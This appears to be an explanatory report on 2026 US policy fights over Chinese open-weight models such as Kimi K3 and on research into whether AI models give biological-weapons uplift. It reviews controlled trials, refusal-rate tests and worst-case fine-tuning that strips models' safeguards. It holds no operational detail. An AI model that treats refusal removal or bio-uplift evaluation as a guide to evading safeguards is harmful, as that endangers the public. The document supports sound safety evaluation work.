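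K3 was less impressive than it first appeared. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that it was about six months behind the best closed models. He noted that all its benchmark scores came from running it at maximum effort, which typically took many more tokens than Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's Sol used on similar tasks. Using more tokens can cancel out the savings from a lower price per token. The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart also tested K3's hacking ability and found it significantly below that of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

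So in July it was clearer that K3 could push down American companies' prices than that it could endanger computer networks. That makes the calls for restrictions look more suspicious, although officials could reasonably worry about the models that would follow K3.

### Dean Ball's prediction

On 17 July Dean Ball posted his thoughts about K3 on X. Ball had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He had recently announced on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that he would build a policy team at OpenAI, where his title was head of strategic futures.

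Another X user, onusoz (2026), reproduced the post in full. Ball guessed that the administration would at some point realize that its "best strategy" was to make it legally risky for American businesses to use Chinese open-weight models. Each agency could do this without a ban by issuing guidance that spread "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). The Federal Reserve, for example, could warn in a bulletin that Chinese models might contain backdoors. Ball wrote that such guidance "needn't be that well justified", because regulated companies would back away anyway. He added that the government probably should not scare off the big cloud companies, since start-ups would then turn to "sketchier providers".

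David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture. The AI Daily Brief's *The Fight Over Which AI Models You Can Use* (2026) reports that Sacks also called the "weaponization of regulatory uncertainty" unacceptable. According to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026), Ball replied that he had not meant to recommend "ill-justified soft-law discouragement" of Chinese models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in the headline, called Ball the AI industry's "supreme village idiot".

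The original post mostly supports Ball's account. He began the passage with "I would guess" and ended it with "I'd assume they will do some version of this." Earlier, he wrote that he might personally be fine with open-weight models as risky as K3. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* also describes him as personally supportive of open models.

But Sacks had some basis for his reading. Ball called the strategy the best one available, advised on how far to take it, and did not say it would be wrong. He also complained that open-weight models discourage investment in AI, which would give OpenAI a reason to dislike them even if they were safe. The post shows what one OpenAI employee expected the government to do, but it is not evidence that OpenAI asked for it.

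### What officials considered

The government had already thought of something similar. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials had considered four measures the year before:

- They could put Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence.
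- Two security offices could issue an advisory about Chinese developers, which would discourage American companies from using their models.
- An executive order could allow American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.
- The Commerce Department could use its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. Some of those officials, including Sriram Krishnan, had since left, and the people worried about national security had become more vocal.

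After K3 appeared, the administration's main complaint became theft. In April, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, had promised to crack down on foreign companies that exploit American models, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. He now accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. He praised ordinary distillation as a way to make smaller, more efficient models, but condemned covert, industrial-scale copying. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" in such cases. The administration could therefore defend open weights in general while threatening the companies that published the best ones.

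The public evidence that Moonshot built K3 by copying Fable 5 was weak. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June and was then offline for nearly three weeks because of the government's order, so Moonshot had little time to copy it. Ball did not think distillation explained K3's performance, while Mowshowitz called the model "somewhat distilled". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied his company's.

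Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) pointed out that the government's allegations were about fraudulent access to American models and smuggled chips. A company could do both and still keep its model closed.

### The open letter and Amodei's reply

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, and the longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes them. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Many of them had a commercial interest in free models. Anthropic did not sign, and on 27 July it published a reply by Dario Amodei.

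| Subject | The letter | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Open weights create rivals in models, cloud services, chips and applications, which lowers prices | Agrees, at least for some uses |
| Customer control | Customers can keep their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier | Agrees |
| Defence | Defenders need models as capable as the attackers' | Doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more |
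| Outside scrutiny | Many researchers can find flaws and develop safeguards | Doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop |
| Distillation | Usually legitimate; governments should deal with unlawful copying through targeted rules | Agrees on targeted rules and wants a crackdown on industrial-scale copying |
| Other policies | More computing for start-ups and researchers, and no premature restrictions | Chip controls, and mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models |

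The signatories conceded that open weights are risky, but argued that closed models are dangerous too, because criminals can breach them and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If a few companies run all the advanced models, each company also becomes a single point of failure.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. That danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one it kept secret.

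His second fear was misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Here he did think open models could be riskier, but he thought that stopping American businesses from using them would achieve nothing, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He acknowledged that a ban would protect companies like his from competition and wrote that this "has never been my goal".

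This is a real argument against the restrictions officials were discussing, and a company that only wanted to get rid of Chinese competitors would have had no reason to make it. But the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, called Anthropic's position ambiguous. Amodei praised open models that lack dangerous capabilities, but he did not say directly what should happen once open models have dangerous hacking abilities, which the industry expected within a year.

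Alexander also tried to find out who was leading the campaign against open weights and found that "nobody's admitted to it". Most AI safety organizations had stayed neutral. A few had proposed policies that would make open-weight models impossible, but described this as collateral damage rather than a goal. Alexander opposed spending political effort on a ban before an attack had made the danger obvious.

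### Do Amodei's measures remove what makes open models good?

Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, thought Amodei was asking for a ban by other means. The headline of Masnick (2026), *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, continues that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". In the article (Techdirt, 2026), Masnick accepts that the chip controls aren't aimed at a business model, has doubts about the testing, and treats the action against distillation as what reveals Amodei's intent.

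The chip controls probably deserved more of his suspicion, because they have done more than any other American policy to slow the developers of the best open models. In November the Commerce Department introduced a rule to restrict Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and predicted that the gap would grow to a year or more if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing.

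However, chip controls slow closed Chinese models just as much as open ones and don't affect open models from American companies. Because they target developers by country, they are a poor tool for getting rid of open weights. They may even have encouraged Chinese companies to publish their weights. Ball suggested that China allows this partly because its companies lack the computing power to serve customers themselves. K3's launch gives that some support, since Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions when demand nearly exhausted its capacity.

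Distillation is harder to judge. Masnick argues that a safety test would catch a dangerous model however its developer had trained it, so punishing distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. This would be right if every developer had to take the test, but an American law could not force Moonshot to take one in China. Amodei wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, with even the Chinese Communist Party agreeing to it. Until that happens, making distillation harder is one of the few ways to affect what Chinese companies can build. Testing would also not address Amodei's main fear, that China will overtake the United States.

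The commercial benefit to Anthropic is still obvious, because a competitor that trains on Claude's answers gets some of the results of Anthropic's research for the price of a subscription. Critics also found Anthropic's complaints about copying odd because the company had, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* noted, paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

A better objection is that Anthropic could protect itself. IDC's *In Defense of Open Models* (2026) observed that the owner of a closed model decides who can use it and how much, and so can limit requests and suspend suspicious accounts. According to PPC Land's summary, Amodei answered in a footnote that the people responsible use many fake accounts, and that Anthropic often can't identify them until they have copied a good deal.

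Events since then have given IDC's view some support. In October Anthropic introduced new defences, and it claimed that outsiders could now extract 90 to 99 percent less of Claude's reasoning, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). It had also banned tens of thousands of accounts. Sacks suggested that defences like these made government action less urgent. Anthropic asked other American companies to adopt similar defences, because the copying would otherwise move to the least protected model. That seems a fair reason for companies to cooperate, but it is a weak reason for sanctions.

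Masnick complained that mandatory testing can become a box-checking exercise that only the largest companies can afford. Amodei would exempt less capable models, which would spare most start-ups and academics. The bigger difficulty for open models is what the test measures. Suppose an open model and a closed model can both plan the same cyberattack, but the closed one refuses 99 out of 100 requests. They would score the same on a test of what the models are able to do, but the closed one would score better on a test of what a determined user could get from them, because anybody can remove the open one's refusals.

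A law based on Anthropic's June framework, which takes safeguards into account, might therefore keep the most capable open models from being published, even without a provision on open weights. Amodei wrote that the tests should settle whether open models are riskier, and he pointed to research, some of it by Anthropic, on training methods that might make them safer. If those methods fail, his policy would amount to a ban on the most dangerous open models. That could well be the right policy, but Masnick is correct that it would also remove some of Anthropic's strongest competitors.

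### What is known about the lobbying?

According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. OpenAI spent $1.2 million on subjects including copyright, cloud computing and cybersecurity. Meta, which signed the letter, spent $5.99 million. These disclosures list subjects but not what the companies asked for, and the quarter ended before K3 appeared.

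Anthropic had also written to the Senate Banking Committee in June, accusing the Chinese company Alibaba of the largest distillation attack on Anthropic so far. Both the letter and the declared lobbying on export controls match what Amodei asked for in public.

The more serious claims come from anonymous sources. One told Axios that leading AI laboratories "or their allies" approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. The source did not name any laboratory, and "allies" could include investors or think tanks.

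The New York Times had better evidence. It cited more than half a dozen current and former government and industry officials in reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* adds that OpenAI was reportedly lobbying for such restrictions even though it had signed the letter. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the number of sources makes its report hard to dismiss.

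Amodei's denial and the Times report could both be true. He denied wanting a ban on open-weight models as a category, but he did ask for unspecified "policy interventions" against distillation. If one of those interventions put Moonshot on the Entity List, American companies would lose access to K3 almost as surely as under a ban. Anthropic could settle this by saying whether it asked for the listing, but it declined to comment to the Times.

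OpenAI was friendlier to open models in its public statements. A spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework to test new models quickly. The article was headlined *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), but it described the companies warning policymakers about the risks. Brockman told reporters that he had taken no part in any conversation with the administration about a ban, which leaves open what his colleagues had discussed.

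Sacks went beyond this evidence when he wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". He inferred this motive from the companies' interests and what he took to be their proposals. Others soon repeated the inference as fact. Within days IDC was analysing "the requests from OpenAI and Anthropic", although nobody had published any such requests.

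Supporters of open models also lobbied. According to the Times, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worked out their case for open models in private messages and calls. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the paper that the dispute was a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and was mostly about money and market power.

### Would restrictions reduce oversight?

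*The Open-Weight Paradox*, by Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions may make AI harder to oversee without making it much safer. Gomes expects that if people lose authorized access to a model and have no supervised alternative, some will use it secretly and others will move to providers outside Western regulation. Countries that cannot afford to train their own models would also depend more on foreign cloud companies.

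Gomes cites a Gartner survey in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This shows that people break rules at work, but not that companies with such rules have less oversight than companies without them. There is also no outside supervision to lose when a model runs on someone's own computer.

The argument is stronger for Chinese models that American cloud companies host, because these companies can see who their customers are and respond to abuse. If the government frightened them into dropping K3, some customers would move to a less careful host, as Ball predicted, while a criminal running a private copy would be unaffected. Restrictions on hosting would therefore reduce oversight somewhat and do little to stop the worst users.

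Gomes also cites the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in 2025 to argue that export controls alone cannot prevent highly capable models from emerging. That remains true, but Moonshot's expected delays suggest that export controls can postpone such models. Gomes proposes building controls into chips, so that others could verify what kind of work a computer was doing, and creating an international body like the one that inspects nuclear sites. This would cover open and closed models equally. It would also take years, because chips already in use are a problem, as Gomes acknowledges.

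### What had Washington done by December?

After the outcry in Silicon Valley, the administration dropped harsh measures for the time being. In early August it finished a framework under which developers can voluntarily let the government review powerful new models for up to 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) cites a Politico report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and sent in edits. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the finished framework covers closed models and explicitly does not restrict open ones after release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

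Congress was more worried about China. In November, after a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China reported that American businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. They also said that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to copy American models. This made the general accusation of distillation stronger than it had been in July. The committees' first group of recommendations was about building a competitive American alternative.

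| Measure | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| General ban on businesses using Chinese models | Not adopted |
| Entity List action over distillation | None by mid-October |
| Limits on government use | Bills would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them |
| Chip controls | New rule on data centres abroad in November; three export bills added to the House defence bill |
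| Action against distillation | Mainly technical defences by OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Testing before release | Voluntary, and only for closed models |

Of his three requests, Amodei had made the most progress on chips. On 8 December AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Congress was on course to pass the new export controls within days, with bipartisan support. The November rule and the companies' own defences were already delaying Chinese releases such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Mandatory testing, the measure that could most directly have kept an open model from the public, had not become law.

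Ball's prediction also came partly true. Three security agencies issued a joint advisory in September, which the House committees drew on in their investigation. The Senate's version of the defence bill would stop the Pentagon from using models by Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other Chinese companies, and models substantially derived from them. Zhou expects such rules to discourage the use of Chinese models outside the government too, because a company that sells software to federal agencies may find it simpler to avoid them altogether.

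## How good is the evidence that open models help people make biological weapons?

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that some models would be too dangerous to release with open weights, partly because they might help people make biological weapons. In autumn 2023 a writer who uses the name 1a3orn checked every citation on that subject and concluded, in the essay *Propaganda or Science*, that none of the cited works was good evidence for the claim. Researchers have since run much better experiments, but few have tested open models.

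### Two tests

1a3orn proposed two tests for evidence that open models help people make biological weapons. The first, the *principle of substitution*, is whether a language model can supply information that people cannot easily get elsewhere, such as from a search engine, a textbook or YouTube. Stopping a chatbot from explaining gunpowder is pointless if an encyclopedia also explains it. The second, the *blocker principle*, is whether a lack of information is what stops people from making the weapons. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium and leave physics textbooks alone.

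The substitution test is the idea of marginal risk under another name. The blocker test is harder to apply. 1a3orn treats each obstacle as a share of the total difficulty, so if information makes up 0.1 percent of it, AI can remove only that 0.1 percent. But an attacker has to get past every obstacle, so the chances multiply. Suppose someone needs information, laboratory skill and materials, and has a one in ten chance of managing each. The chance of managing all three is one in 1,000. If AI raises the first chance to five in ten, the total becomes five in 1,000, with the other two obstacles unchanged. If the person already had a nine in ten chance of finding the information, AI could raise the total by at most a ninth. AI's effect therefore depends on how often people who want to make such a weapon now fail for lack of information, and there is little evidence on that because hardly anyone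 has tried.

### The experiments of 2023

Policy papers most often cited an experiment by Soice and colleagues, who asked three groups of students without graduate training in science to use GPT-4, Bing and other chatbots to find out how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses and gave general advice about how a person might obtain one. No group tried to find the same things with a search engine, and according to 1a3orn the paper did not discuss how much they could have found that way. The experiment therefore could not pass the substitution test. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, still cited it to support a claim that AI will increase the number of people able to commit bioterrorism.

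Gopal and colleagues tested open weights directly. They recruited people whose knowledge of biology ranged from college to graduate level and asked them to pretend they wanted the 1918 pandemic influenza virus as a weapon. The participants questioned both the ordinary version of Meta's Llama 2 and a version that the researchers had fine-tuned to stop refusing and trained on virology papers. They found several, but not all, of the steps on the researchers' checklist.

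The researchers had compiled that checklist from the internet and published science, which shows that experts could find everything on it without AI. They did not measure how much of it non-experts could find without AI. Critics complained about this, and about the researchers training the model on public papers and then blaming it for what it had learned. The researchers then revised their paper. In the revision, they said the virology training had made no difference to the model's behaviour. 1a3orn objected that they reported no experiment comparing models with and without that training.

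Gopal and colleagues also argued that their point did not depend on whether the information was available elsewhere, because language models make a complicated subject quicker and easier to understand, and more people may try a project if it looks easy. 1a3orn replied that somebody could have made the same case against search engines, if they had been invented in 2020. That is a fair objection, since the argument applies to any tool that makes learning easier. However, a good enough language model can look at a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, which a search engine cannot do.

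1a3orn suspected that the research could only ever have reached one conclusion, and noted that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had funded much of it. The missing comparison groups are consistent with that suspicion, but also with researchers who already believed the conclusion and were hurrying to alert policymakers.

### How the researchers replied

A co-author of the Gopal paper replied under the essay and agreed that a group using only Google would have made the study much more rigorous. The co-author said the team had considered including one but decided against it, and also agreed that the paper did not show that existing open models made bioterrorism significantly more likely.

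But the author stood by the claim about future models. The author argued that language models are useful mainly as cheap experts who can explain experimental design or help interpret data, and less as a source of textbook facts. People confident that AI would not help with biological weapons were asked whether they would also bet that it would have almost no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years. Someone who expects AI to speed up medicine has to explain why the same knowledge would be useless to an attacker.

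1a3orn made a good argument that if the danger comes from tutoring, restricting open models would achieve little, because most of the questions an attacker needs to ask are innocent ones about ordinary laboratory work, and closed models already answer those. The best reply is that the owner of a closed model can look at a customer's questions together and notice a pattern, but only if the owner is looking and the customer uses one account.

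Other readers pointed out that the policy paper had not called for a ban on existing models. A footnote said the paper was not claiming that existing models were too risky, and that developers should assess each model and be willing to keep it closed. 1a3orn accepted that the essay should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models, but thought the paper shifted between them, making claims about models that might be far in the future while recommending policies to start soon. One of the paper's co-authors called the criticism of the biological literature valid.

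1a3orn was right on the evidence of 2023. The argument about future models was a forecast that may have been reasonable, but the two experiments did little to support it. Citing them gave the false impression that someone had measured the danger.

### Kapoor and Bommasani's framework

In early 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned the idea of marginal risk into a procedure. Their paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asks anyone who says that open models are dangerous to go through six steps:

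1. Identify the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Give evidence of how much risk open models add.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to studies of several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, and found that the research was not good enough to show how much risk open models added.

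The steps about defence matter a good deal in biology, because an attacker who has only a plan still needs materials, and sellers can check who is ordering them. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, published in early 2026, reported that American law did not require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. David Manheim, a researcher it interviewed, thought that most of the things governments should do to reduce biological risk "have nothing to do with AI". If he is right, regulating DNA sellers could do more good than restricting model weights, even if open models are dangerous.

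The framework also helps reveal a gap in later research. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes uplift studies as a way to apply the concept of marginal risk. These studies test whether AI helps at all. The case for restricting open weights also depends on how much more an attacker could do with an open model than with a closed one that has safeguards, and almost no one has compared the two.

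### Trials in which people wrote plans

OpenAI and the think tank RAND both published controlled trials in January 2024, and Anthropic later ran trials of its own models. In each trial, some participants had only the internet and others also had an AI model. Experts then graded what the participants wrote.

| Trial | Participants | With AI, compared with the internet only |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 36 people in teams, with mixed expertise | No significant difference in how workable the attack plans were |
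| OpenAI, 2024 (GPT-4) | 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students | Accuracy higher by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students; not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 (Claude Opus 4) | Small groups given up to two days | Average score of 63 percent against 25 percent |
| Anthropic, 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) | 33 biologists with PhD-level training | Average score of 0.64 against 0.37; significant |

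RAND's teams used models with their safeguards on and sometimes ran into refusals, so the trial probably understates what someone could get from an open model modified not to refuse. In OpenAI's study, the biologists used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, while the students used the ordinary one. The biologists gained more from AI than the students did, but we cannot tell how much of the difference came from their expertise and how much from the version they used.

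In Anthropic's 2025 trial, participants drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that those with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. Anthropic had considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and thought that five or more would mean significant additional risk. It decided that 2.53 was too close to the limit and released the model with stricter safeguards, including classifiers that block answers about biological weapons.

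The threshold of five was badly chosen for this trial because the group without AI averaged 25 percent, so even perfect plans from everyone with AI would have given a ratio of only four. A ratio also doesn't measure whether a plan would work. The biologists who used Mythos Preview did significantly better than those without it, but even their best plans were not fully workable.

The results suggest that AI's help with planning grew between 2024 and 2026, but the tasks, participants and grading differed too much to show how large the increase was. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such estimates directly, because the studies range from written tests to laboratory work.

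*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also reports a large effect, from a trial of novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. It describes novices with AI as "4.16× more accurate" than novices with only the internet. That figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. Novices with AI often did as well as human experts or better. They scored lower than novices without AI on only one set, which asked for long written answers about virology (0.534 compared with 0.582).

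### 153 novices in a laboratory

Writing a good plan is much easier than carrying it out. Until 2026, the public evidence on laboratory work came from a few very small trials, including one with ten people at Los Alamos National Laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far.

The study recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Half were studying or had studied biological subjects. The study randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real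 laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They received safety training but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). More of the participants with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent, compared with 55.3 percent of those without it). That difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but met it when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session.

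People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. After the trial, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility that AI made success less likely.

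Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. By the end of the trial, people in the AI group considered AI less useful than they had near the beginning, while people without AI increasingly believed it would have helped them. Those who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

The study had better safeguards against bias than the 2023 experiments. The researchers registered their main measure before the trial, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Each had one representative on the advisory board. The researchers published a result that was not alarming, whatever these funders may have wanted.

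### What the null result means

A trial can find no significant difference even when there is one. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people in either group finished that the trial had little *statistical power*, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like this would have had a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect, rising to 73 percent if AI had tripled the odds.

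The trial is better evidence against very large effects. The combined estimate makes it unlikely that performance on a typical task improves by more than about 2.6 times, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues call the likely benefit modest. How much that benefit matters depends on how many people are already close to being able to make a weapon, because doubling a number that is almost zero adds very little danger.

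It also matters why AI did not help more. Newer models could help more if novices failed because the models gave them bad advice, but might not change much if novices failed mainly because they were clumsy in the laboratory. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). They work with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and ran the analysis with RAND.

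One of the core tasks began with choosing the right materials and method, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials, and only 12 of them went on to succeed, which made laboratory skill look like the main problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of those 56 had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones, and they counted only 29 people whose choices could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 percent, about twice the 21 percent for 12 out of 56. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models often gave wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly written questions.

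This is good evidence that the trial underestimates current models. We can't tell by how much, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the most careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed even if they had chosen correctly. To find out, we would have to repeat the trial with current models and a new internet-only group.

Jia, Bostock and Mak, who also write for SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026). *Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people learn by doing, such as how to keep a sample free of contamination. They say that the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic laboratory skills, so a would-be attacker's inexperience is poor protection. The trial supports them on growing cells, which more than half of the people without AI managed, although Hong and colleagues had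 expected it to depend heavily on skills that biologists usually learn from a mentor. But most novices could not complete the whole sequence in eight weeks, even in a well-equipped laboratory with the materials already there.

### Novices and experts

Most of the trials recruited novices because novices far outnumber trained biologists. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, according to Transformer, yet biological attacks are still extremely rare. If AI gave many more people the same abilities, it would be more likely that one of them wanted to carry out an attack.

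But most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers. A biologist can tell when a model is wrong, ask better follow-up questions and do the laboratory work. Transformer reported that in the companies' own tests, models generally helped experts work faster and confused novices. That fits Anthropic's result with Mythos Preview. No published trial appears to have tested whether AI helps trained biologists with this kind of work in a laboratory, so it is hard to say how worried we should be.

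*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* distinguishes several kinds of attacker. A lone attacker gains information from a model but still lacks skill and equipment. An organized group can divide the work among people with different skills. An insider at a laboratory may already have authorized access, so a model's safeguards make less difference. A government can already do so much that a model may add relatively little, but even a small improvement could matter to one with specialists and advanced facilities.

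These differences affect the case against open weights because the people most able to take advantage of downloading the best models are the ones the trials have studied least. Running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes expertise and expensive computers, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* expects their misuse to be concentrated among well-resourced attackers. A lone novice would find it easier to use a chatbot on a website, including one of the many sites that host open models.

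### Tests of open models

The trials by OpenAI, Anthropic and Hong's team all used closed models, though sometimes without their usual safeguards. A closed model without safeguards is a reasonable stand-in for an open model of the same ability. Since open models are only months behind closed ones, the models in Hong's trial from the summer of 2025 are probably a better guide to the open models of early 2026 than to those of December 2025.

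To find out what an attacker could do with its open model, a developer has to modify the model as an attacker would. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* therefore says that a worst-case assessment must consider harmful fine-tuning. It also reports that the best methods for making weights resist such changes withstand only several hundred steps of training.

In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained it to be as good as possible at tasks related to making biological threats and let it browse the web. The resulting model still did worse at these tasks than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of biological danger. gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biological capabilities available from open models. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing it.

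That is a much better test than asking an ordinary model harmful questions and counting refusals. But it only measured how well the model did on tests, and nobody tried to make anything. OpenAI also chose the training and the tests, and an attacker may find a better method after the weights are public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that no existing method gives reliable assurance about models that anyone can change.

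The American start-up Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with twelve other open models on tests by SecureBio, and shows how much open models now know about biology.

| Subject of the test | Score for comparison with experts | Beam | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
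| Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Practical virology, text questions only | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

The second column gives the experts' own score for virology, and a score above the experts' average or median for the other tests. All 13 models beat the second-column score in the test about dangerous pathogens. But a model's test scores can be a poor guide to what people achieve with it in a laboratory. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, published an account of what one of the Hong study's co-authors learned from the trial. He recalled that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions. The novices had access to o3 and other models, but they did not do significantly better than the people using only the internet.

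Reflection AI also gave the models 398 high-risk biology requests that they should have refused. Beam refused 64.6 percent of them, and only Meta's Muse Glimmer refused more, at 77.1 percent. Ten of the 13 models refused fewer than 36 percent, so an attacker would often not need to remove an open model's safeguards.

The company then ran a small trial. Twenty people with no background in science or engineering had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using only Beam or only Kimi K3. Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but most of the difference came from one Kimi K3 user who scored 56. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gave novices material help.

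The very low scores suggest that a novice would not get far in five hours with either model. However, the trial had no group with only a search engine, the same omission 1a3orn had criticized in 2023, so it could not measure what the models added to the internet. Reflection AI also does not say, in its account of the biology tests, that it fine-tuned Beam to comply with harmful requests, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss, so some of Beam's lower score could have come from refusals that an attacker could remove.

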